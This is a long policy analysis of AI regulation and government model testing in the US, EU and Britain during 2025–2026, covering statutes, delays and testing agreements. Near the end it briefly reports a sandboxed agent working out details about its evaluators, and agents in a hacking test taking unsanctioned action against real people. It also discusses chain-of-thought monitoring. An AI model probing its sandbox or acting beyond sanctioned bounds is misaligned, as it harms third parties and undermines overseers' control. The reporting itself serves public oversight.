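| Protect people from unfair decisions made with AI (Colorado) | Companies that make or use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending | January 2027, originally February 2026 | $20,000 per violation | Delayed, then narrowed |

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used this power to make AI developers report. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended the existing reporting duty and kept the quarterly one from taking effect.

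Losing the first duty was a real retreat, though a modest one at the time, because the duty mainly concerned plans for future models. Some models have since crossed the threshold, and the federal government no longer has a legal right to advance notice of them. California has filled part of the gap, but its law took effect more than 11 months after the revocation and doesn't require developers to report their training plans.

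### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a less demanding bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, in force |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one before training, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Write, follow and publish one |
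| Dangerous models | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban; publish a summary of the risk assessment at release |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down fully | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None; report how far outside evaluators took part |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
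| Use inside the company | The same duty of care as for release | Send the state regular summaries of the risks |
| Large computing providers | Check customers who buy enough computing power to train such a model | No such duty |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

Most of the differences make SB 53 weaker than SB 1047, including its much lower penalties. If the computing for a model cost $500 million, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $50 million for a first violation that caused serious harm, 50 times the maximum under SB 53.

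The most important difference between SB 1047 and SB 53 is probably who sets the standard. SB 1047 would have required reasonable care whatever a company's safety plan contained, and a court could have found the plan inadequate. Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the developer writes that framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. A cautious developer that commits to more in its framework therefore takes on stricter legal duties.

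None of this makes SB 53 a retreat. In September 2024, Californian law did not require developers to publish a safety framework or report incidents, and since January 2026 it has required both. Supporters of SB 1047 can fairly call SB 53 a poor substitute, but SB 1047 never became law. Although the legislature got less in 2025 than it had wanted in 2024, people lost no existing protection.

Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous. SB 53 kept the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and added a revenue threshold, so it doesn't solve the problem he raised. Drift is possible, because if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, SB 53 will cover fewer of them without anyone amending it. A state agency must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027,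 which gives lawmakers a chance to notice any drift. If they ignore such a recommendation, that will be some evidence for the charge of dismantling by default.

### New York and Colorado

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the act close to California's SB 53. They also created an office to oversee developers and kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's usual 15 days.

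The June 2025 version was stricter than the law New York ended up with. But New York had no frontier AI law before, so from January 2027 companies will have more duties there than they had in 2024. The ledger therefore lists the law as "added, then narrowed".

Colorado is a clearer case of retreat. Its 2024 law was the first broad American statute on AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess the effects of their systems. In August 2025 legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026, saying they needed time to improve the law. In May 2026 they replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027. The replacement keeps duties to tell people about automated decisions and to let them ask for a human review, but drops the duty of care and the impact assessments.

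Someone who checked on Colorado's law in autumn 2025 would have recorded a delay of about five months. During that delay, opponents got the law rewritten. The law had little to do with frontier models, but what happened to it is a good reason to keep a line in the ledger open when a legislature sets a new date.

### Attempts to override the states

While states were adding duties, some members of Congress tried to stop them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked the enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause that July by 99 to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and neither attempt changed the duties that states had imposed.

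Later proposals offered federal duties in exchange for limits on state law. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026, would have overridden certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *US Federal*, from the law firm DLA Piper, explains that developers would also have had to report to the government and undergo outside audits, with civil penalties for some violations. An observer would have had to record the proposal as both an advance and a retreat, because it was stricter than SB 53 on audits but would have suspended parts of state law and prevented states from trying anything tougher until 2029. Illinois had just passed its own frontier safety bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

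LawAI, a research institute on AI law, reports that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept an override. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts finally agreed, partly because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* reports that other House Democrats who lead their party's work on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

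In July Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the developer's size, including independent audits and incident reports. The bill was still meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules. Capitol Releases quoted supporters including Andrew Freedman of Fathom, who wanted private verifiers to compete and be accountable for real-world outcomes because he thought legislation moves too slowly.

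### What Congress had before it in December 2026

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that were competing for attention by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards |
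| Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside AI companies; developers are liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways; the government can limit how fast capabilities grow |

All of them belong in the ledger as proposals with no start date. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

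The FRONTIER Act also shows why each entry needs the date of the text. The July version was meant to set uniform national standards, while Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws alone. A headline about "the FRONTIER Act" could refer to either version, and the two would affect a company in California quite differently.

The sequence from the ten-year ban to the proposals of December shows members of Congress asking for more than they did in 2025, but their support commits them to little until there is a vote. House committees approved 11 AI bills in summer 2026, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed just one act under enacted legislation at the end of 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. That act creates a binding duty concerning intimate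 images, including AI-generated ones, that people publish without consent, but it does not address catastrophic risk.

### The EU's lines

The EU's AI Act binds far more companies than any American law, and its duties start on different dates. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, changed only some of those dates. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) lists the new ones.

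| Duty | Start | Maximum fine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document general-purpose models; for those with systemic risk, also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m | Unchanged |
| Control high-risk AI in areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing | December 2027, originally August 2026 | 3% or €15m | Delayed by 16 months |
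| Control high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2028, originally August 2027 | 3% or €15m | Delayed by 12 months |
| Do not offer "nudification" apps or AI that generates child sexual abuse material | December 2026 | 7% or €35m | Added |
| Make it easier for victims to prove that an AI system harmed them (AI Liability Directive) | None | Damages | Never enacted |

Where the table gives two figures for a company's fine, the higher one applies. A nudification app turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude.

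The first line matters most for frontier safety, and the amendment kept it. OpenAI and Anthropic still had their duties, although someone who read only that the EU had "delayed the AI Act" could easily think otherwise. In July 2025 executives from more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause that would also have covered general-purpose models, but the amendment didn't grant it.

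The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people suing over harm from AI. In some cases, it would have let courts order a company to hand over evidence, or presume that the company's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, opposed the decision.

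The Commission gave up a proposal that had not become law, so no victim lost a right they could already use. A revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, partly replaces the proposal. It treats software as a product, covers death, injury and damaged property, and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. It doesn't help a person whom a hiring system rejected because of their sex. Whether giving up the proposal was a retreat depends on whether one thinks a Commission proposal is a promise, though it is weaker than a promise because Parliament and the member states could have rejected it anyway.

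### The high-risk delay in detail

The postponed high-risk duties are harder to judge, because the EU had already enacted them and set a start date. They require companies that make high-risk systems to manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Companies and public bodies that use the systems have duties as well. The Omnibus entered into force six days before most of these duties would have begun to apply.

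The Commission's main reason for the delay was that companies did not have the tools to comply. Technical standards were supposed to turn general phrases such as "appropriate" accuracy into specific tests, but the European standards bodies had missed their August 2025 deadline. Some countries had also not appointed the authorities to supervise the rules. By this reasoning, starting on time would have made companies spend money guessing what the standards would require, then spend again when the standards arrived.

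Critics replied that the Act never made the duties depend on standards. A company that follows a standard gets a valuable legal presumption that it complies, but it can also show compliance in other ways. If standards are missing, the Commission can adopt common specifications. Many members of standards committees work for companies that the rules will bind, so waiting for the committees gives industry some influence over when its duties start. More than 120 civil society groups had already warned in November 2025 that the wider omnibus package would be a historic rollback of digital rights.

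The standards were late, and a small company would have struggled without them. That made some delay reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the delay had to be 16 months. If the main standards are ready by the end of 2026, companies will have almost a year to apply them, which seems generous but not absurd. If the standards slip to late 2027, companies will face the same obstacle on the new date, and the pressure for another delay will be strong.

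The Commission first proposed a date that depended on when the standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. This could mean a longer wait, but it gives observers definite dates to check.

A postponement is easier to accept as technical if the duty is the same when it starts, as is true of most of the high-risk duties. Legislators also rejected a proposal to stop registering systems that their makers had judged exempt from the high-risk rules. But the same amendment moved AI in machinery out of the Act's direct reach and left it to the EU's separate machinery rules. That change should be recorded as "narrowed", because "delay" doesn't describe it.

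High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless someone significantly changes their design, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Moving the start date therefore also moves the cut-off for the exemption, which is the least visible drawback of the change.

Suppose private companies launch 30 new high-risk systems a month and use each one for five years without a major redesign. During the 16-month delay they launch 480. If all of these had to comply from December 2027, each would operate outside the rules for eight months on average, or 320 system-years in total. Under the exemption, they stay outside the rules for all five years, or 2,400 system-years, and 87 per cent of the lost protection falls after the delay ends. The numbers are invented, and companies that redesign their systems often would lose the exemption sooner, but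 a short postponement can leave systems outside the rules for years.

Other law still applies in the meantime. An employer who discriminates with software breaks equality law, and data protection law limits some automated decisions. But there is no duty to check a system before it harms someone.

Compared with the 2024 Act, the delay is a retreat, because the law no longer requires these checks from August 2026. The delay has a plausible technical reason, and for most of the rules it is temporary. It would have been only a technical adjustment if the new date had closely followed the expected arrival of the standards and systems launched during the delay had to comply afterwards. A second postponement, or a rewrite like Colorado's before December 2027, would make it a retreat in substance as well as in timing.

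The postponement of the EU's duties for high-risk systems shows very little about frontier safety. The EU classes a hiring system that scores CVs as high-risk even if its model is years old, and frontier models are subject to separate duties that the EU did not postpone.

### Britain's missing bill

In Britain, Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In February that year, Peter Kyle had said this might require companies to share test data with the government, tell it when they planned to build systems above a certain level of capability, and run safety tests with independent oversight, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*.

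The promise became vaguer almost at once. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out the government's legislative plans, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and named no bill, as Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) noted. By December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had all but confirmed there would be no AI bill, according to CIPR's *December AI policy update* (2025). Ministers planned to rely instead on online safety law, a new measure against child sexual abuse material and UK AISI's continuing work.

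The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI, particularly about illegal AI-generated content. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, found that ministers had not used these powers by October. The powers place no duty on AI companies until ministers use them, so they should not appear in the ledger as a duty.

*Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises UK AISI but points out that it is not a regulator. Companies do not have to report incidents to it, and it cannot make a company act when the two disagree about whether a model is safe.

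The committee identified ten gaps. Comparing them with SB 53 and with the EU's rules gives some idea of how unusual Britain's position is.

| Gap in British law | Does California fill it? | Does the EU fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Partly | Partly |
| Legal power to get access to models | No | Yes |
| Independent verification of safety claims | No | Partly |
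| Controls on training, containment and use inside the company | Partly | Partly |
| Safety evidence before release | Partly | Partly |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Yes | Yes |
| Power to restrict or halt a model | No | Yes |
| Safeguards for releases that no one can reverse, such as open weights | No | No |
| Liability and redress | No | Partly |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

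A gap that is "partly" filled can still leave much open. On thresholds, for example, both laws define the worst kinds of harm but let companies decide much of what counts as an acceptable risk. California fills two of the gaps completely and the EU four, so the committee was asking Britain to go further than either. Incident reporting is the easiest place to start, because the largest developers already have to do it in California and the EU, and an extra report to London would add little work.

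### Why ministers resist

Asked in May 2026 about binding rules, one minister defended the lack of a bill by saying that existing regulations apply to AI "at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. A hospital or bank that uses AI, for example, must follow the rules for hospitals or banks. This is a reasonable answer for many everyday harms, but not for a model that escapes from a developer's test environment before anyone has bought it. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that existing law was "patchy and confused" even for ordinary uses. The committee also complained that developers could pass liability on to customers who were less able to prevent harm.

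The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, took a different position at the Labour conference that autumn. He said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) asked lawyers about the claimed ban. John Buyers of the firm CMS said Narayan was overstating the law, since a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, which isn't the same as a ban.

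A larger problem with the argument is that most of the models that worry people in Britain come from abroad, and British copyright law doesn't reach foreign training. In Getty Images v Stability AI, the photo agency dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Copyright law therefore cannot do the job of a safety law for these models.

When Narayan spoke, backbenchers were pressing for something much stronger than the manifesto had promised. The Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced a bill in September to ban the development and use of artificial superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers supported the bill, but the government did not. Bills of this kind rarely pass without government support, so Sobel's should count for little in the ledger, either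 as an advance or, if it fails, as a retreat.

On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. He made the most serious argument against it, which is that Britain might lose access to the models if it legislated alone. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, adds that officials feared UK AISI could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created. According to Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, Reynolds also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear.

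Companies sometimes keep products out of markets whose rules they dislike. In 2024 Meta chose not to release an image-processing model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. Britain could become less safe if its hospitals, banks and cyber defenders lost the best models. UK AISI's access is also valuable, and a hostile relationship with developers could damage it.

Still, Reynolds's argument is strongest against mandatory testing and weak against several of the committee's other proposals. The EU has had binding duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, and the leading American developers still sell there. Companies would lose less by leaving Britain, a smaller market, but the burden of staying depends on the duty. An incident report takes a few hours. An independent test could delay a release for weeks, and neither California nor the EU requires every frontier model to pass one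 before release, so nobody knows how companies would react. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, said that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

The government says it would rather have an international agreement, and wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a Manchester Compact on AI safety. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) notes that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has kept open the possibility of introducing protections before those talks end.

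The British line is therefore "never enacted". The government has retreated from a promise, and on independent testing ministers have moved from delay to refusal. Labour could still keep the rest of its pledge before the next election, due by 2029. A bill that required companies to report incidents and gave UK AISI a legal right of access would deliver much of what Kyle described in 2024, even without a duty to test every model before release.

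## Testing agreements and the publication of results

No British or American law lets a government testing body demand access to a frontier model, so UK AISI and the US centre have to ask for it. Companies consent through testing agreements, often memorandums of understanding, which record what each side intends to do but are hard to enforce. The number of agreements signed doesn't show how much access evaluators get. One company might give them an afternoon with a finished product, while another might give them a month with an unreleased model that has its protections removed.

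Six questions help distinguish a change of words from a real retreat. Most of the American answers below come from NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced the May 2026 agreements. The British answers come mainly from DSIT's annual report and a joint test by the two bodies in July 2026.

| Question | US centre | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those of five American developers, including some still unreleased | More than 30 advanced models by March 2026 |
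| Before or after release? | Both | Both |
| For how long? | Up to 30 days under the June 2026 order, if the company agrees | Unknown |
| With safeguards on or off? | Often reduced or removed | Off for the American models in the joint test |
| Who sees the results? | The company and several agencies; the public rarely | The company and the government; the public sometimes |
| Can the evaluators delay a release? | No | No |

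### Why evaluators want the safeguards off

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch some of what gets through. A test with these safeguards on measures how much help an ordinary user could get, while a test with them off measures what the model could do for someone who had stolen it or got around the filters. Evaluators who leave the safeguards on may also mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. A company takes a risk when it gives outside evaluators an unprotected version, so its willingness to do so is a good sign that their access is real.

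UK AISI and CAISI used such access in a joint test in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with the strongest American models, whose safeguards the evaluators had disabled.

In the first experiment, the evaluators gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. They recorded how far it got, from crashing the program to running code of its choosing, which would let an attacker take over the target. The strongest models reached that last stage on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 on none. In the second experiment, the models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models,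 and finished the attack in one of its ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the scores probably overstate what the models could do to a well-run company.

The way Kimi K3 was hosted limited the evaluators' access, so they ran only a selection of their tests and based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on the first experiment alone. This happened with a model that was already public. An agreement that promises "access" to an unreleased model without specifying the kind could leave evaluators worse off.

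### The American agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American testing agreements in August 2024. According to the trade publication CyberScoop, OpenAI later said that the American and British institutes had studied what ChatGPT could do in hacking, chemistry and biology, and that the work had expanded to its AI agents. OpenAI also credited NIST with insights into two previously unknown vulnerabilities. The company has an interest in describing its cooperation with government as productive, but specific security flaws are better evidence that testing took place than a signed agreement is.

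On 5 May 2026 the US centre added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which a spokesperson described to Axios as "ongoing". NIST said only that the new terms reflected the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Outsiders would need to compare the old and new texts to tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic now have to do more or less than in 2024.

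The details NIST did disclose suggest fairly deep access. The agreements support testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint research on testing methods as well as evaluations related to national security.

By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. This is strong evidence against the early 2025 prediction that the testing would stop, but much weaker evidence about how many models the centre examined before release, because NIST's figure appears to include assessments after release and other research. If evaluators tested one model for hacking, biology and chemistry both before and after release, that could count as six evaluations. At that rate, 40 evaluations would cover only about seven models.

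The American centre's figure of 40 does not show that it does more testing than UK AISI, because the two organisations count different things. UK AISI's figure of more than 30 is the number of models it has tested.

### The June order and its unpublished rules

An earlier draft of the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 reportedly had a 90-day review window, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The final order cut it to 30 days.

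The centre's recent work gives some idea of what it can do in 30 days. The Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI (2026) finished assessing it on 8 July, 22 days later. The assessment of Kimi K3 appeared a week after that model's release, though the evaluators called it preliminary. So 30 days is long enough to run a standard set of tests on one model. It may be too short to look for behaviour that appears only after long use, or for a team of a few dozen people to test models from several companies that submit them in the same month.

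The order left the details to a framework, which the administration finalised in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published it. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued federal agencies for information. The two sides reached an agreement that month. But the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

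The order may also have moved the work. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the order assigned a new group to do what the centre was already doing. If the new group tests as many models as the centre did, and as thoroughly, the government has moved the work without cutting it, but outsiders would need to see the framework to check.

### What the centre stopped publishing

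A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's report, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials. The centre was expected to continue testing and to share its findings inside government.

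In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In November the Associated Press story carried by ABC News said that the centre "has stopped publishing its research".

That is too strong, because NIST's website has assessments from after the reported instruction. The table combines NIST's list of the centre's output with individual reports from elsewhere on the NIST site.

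| Date | Model | Developer's country |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, jointly with UK AISI | US |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1, jointly with UK AISI | US |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | China |
| November 2025 (date of testing) | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | China |
| April 2026 (date of testing) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China |
| 17 July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | China |
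| 23 July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3, jointly with UK AISI | China |
| After 14 August 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | China |

Two of the eight reports cover American models and six cover Chinese ones. No reports came out in June 2026, but two came out in July, more than in any other month in the table. At least three of the six reports on Chinese models came out after the instruction. The count may be incomplete, since NIST's list omits CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking and may omit others.

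The number of reports therefore did not fall after June 2026. The large change came earlier. The last report in the table on an American model dates from December 2024, a month before Trump returned to office and about 18 months before the instruction. Compared with 2024, the centre has retreated from telling the public what it finds in American models. The instruction could have stopped reports on American models that the centre was about to publish, but nobody outside government can count those.

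It is also unclear why the Chinese reports continued. Officials may have exempted them because assessing adversaries' systems is part of the centre's mandate, or may have lifted the pause within weeks.

Part of the imbalance has an innocent explanation. The Chinese models in these reports are mostly "open-weight", meaning anyone can download and run them. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud computers without needing DeepSeek's permission. An American company that lends an unreleased model has trade secrets to protect and can ask for confidentiality. But confidentiality can't explain all of the imbalance, because in April 2026 the AI Security Institute published its own evaluation of the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, one of the most sensitive American models of the year.

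The public still learns a little about American models from CAISI's reports on Chinese models, which use the American ones for comparison. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. It also found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive questions about biology than the American models it was compared with. These reports show where a Chinese model falls short of American ones, but they don't fully report the American models' weaknesses.

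Some results also reach the public through the centre's partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a chemistry test that Scale AI developed with the centre and released in October 2026. The test has 600 questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. This research is useful, but it came from a company that sells testing services, and the partnership dates from February 2025. It can't replace the government's own findings on a particular model.

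### Britain loses access for a few weeks

UK AISI depends on the goodwill of American companies and, as became clear in September 2026, of the American government. Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

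A senior administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American models were secure before companies shared them with partners, and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month the company had not submitted a model. The request had no stated legal force, but Anthropic had reason to take it seriously because the US government had blocked the company earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

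On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted this as a softer American attitude to international safety work. The reversal allowed the companies to share their models again but did not require them to. An observer would still want to know whether the institute then tested Mythos 5.1 and how much time it had to do so.

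This was a real but brief loss of pre-deployment testing, and almost none of the usual evidence would have revealed it. UK AISI kept its name, mandate, budget and staff, and nobody had announced the end of an agreement, so only someone who checked individual models would have noticed. The episode also weakens the argument that Britain should avoid a testing law to protect its early access, since Britain lost some of that access without passing one.

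The security reason for the American request has some merit. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, it makes sense to repair the most important systems before giving more people access to the model. But UK AISI is a government body that works with the American centre on this kind of risk, and the two had published their joint test of Kimi K3 two months earlier. A short, fixed head start for the Americans would have served the purpose without making the British evaluators wait for an indefinite review.

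### What UK AISI does with its access

The AI Security Institute's agreements with AI companies contain different commitments. At the end of 2025, the institute described a new research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint publications. Its work with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere is part of wider memorandums between those companies and the British government. A research partnership can produce good science without guaranteeing the institute access to the next model before its release.

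In its first two years, the UK's AI Security Institute told the public little about the overall pattern of its test results. *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public analysis of trends in the tests it had run since November 2023. The institute published the report after dropping "safety" from its name, so on this measure it became more open after the renaming.

An observer can also use the institute's publications to check whether research on loss of control and alignment survived. Both did:

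- One subject of the partnership with Google DeepMind is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which evaluators read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers and look for signs of bad intentions. Another is socio-affective alignment, which concerns how AI systems affect people who form social or emotional ties with them.
- In an experiment from spring 2026, the institute put the AI agent OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it from affecting or learning about the outside. Despite the researchers' precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

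The AI Security Institute's home page still listed safeguards, alignment and control among its technical work in autumn 2026.

The institute's publications can't show how it divides its staff between subjects. Its public evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 and its comparison of leading open-weight models all measured hacking ability. This could be because hacking now takes up much of the testing programme, or because results on biological weapons are too sensitive to publish.

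The AI Security Institute has also published findings that embarrassed it, which suggests that protecting its reputation is not its only concern. In summer 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations.

On 29 November its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent a four-page letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Burnham read parts of it to a committee of MPs the next day, and the government published it that afternoon. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that evidence showed this was speeding up development. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

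The passages Burnham read contain a judgement about the future and no test results, so they are weak evidence of how many models the institute examines but much better evidence of its remit. In 2025 sceptics feared that a "security" institute would stop working on loss of control, but in 2026 its directors raised the subject with the prime minister. The quick publication also let MPs question Burnham about the warning while it was still news.

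### Should results be secret?

The case for secrecy is stronger than it was in 2024, because the models are more dangerous. The instruction to the US centre came as officials worried that people could use models such as Mythos for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. A detailed report could tell an attacker which model to use and how to get past its safeguards. If test questions are published, developers may also train later models on them, deliberately or not, and the scores then stop measuring ability. Max Fenkell of Scale gave this as the reason for keeping the chemistry test data private. Companies may also be more willing to lend an unprotected model if they know that its faults won't be made public.

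If test results aren't published, nobody outside government can tell a thorough test from a token one. Officials could play down a bad result for a favoured company, and the company could still tell customers that the government had tested its model. ABC News compares AI testing with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars and share the data with the public. The comparison is limited because published AI test results, unlike crash test data, could help someone cause the harm being tested for.

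The arguments for publishing and for withholding results mostly concern different information, so a government can respect both. The report on Kimi K3 gives scores, numbers of attempts and the limits of the tests, but no working attack. UK AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview while Anthropic was still restricting access to the model. Security is a good reason to withhold methods, test questions and details of unfixed flaws, but not the name of a released model, the dates of the test, the state of the safeguards, the subjects covered or whether the evaluators finished. A company may want to hide the existence of an unreleased model, but the government could publish these facts on the day of release.

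The security case for secrecy is also weaker for the American testing framework than for the test results. Parts of the framework might show attackers what officials fear most, but the administration could black those out and still let the public learn which agencies do the testing and what happens if they find something dangerous.

Publication also lets researchers compare one government's conclusions with another's. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it estimated that the best American models led the best Chinese ones by about eight months in general ability. The British institute found leading open-weight models only four to seven months behind on hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The figures measure different things, so both could be right. Anyone planning for cyber-attacks would want the British figure, and would not have known the two differed if both bodies had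 kept their results private.

Companies can hold back results too. At the hearing with Burnham, Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. An agreement should therefore settle who has final approval over a public report. A company needs some chance to remove trade secrets and dangerous details, but if it can also remove unflattering conclusions, readers get the company's version of the results.

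### Why counting agreements can mislead

The number of agreements is easy to find, and a minister can quote it in a speech, but it leaves out everything the six questions cover. Two invented countries illustrate this.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 5 | 2 |
| Models each company submits a year | 1 | 4 |
| Days of access to each model | 3 | 30 |
| Safeguards | On | Off |
| Total days of access a year | 15 | 240 |

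Country A has more than twice as many agreements as Country B, but Country B's evaluators get 16 times as much access, and that access is more useful. If Country A signed an agreement with a sixth company on the same terms, its total access would rise from 15 days to 18.

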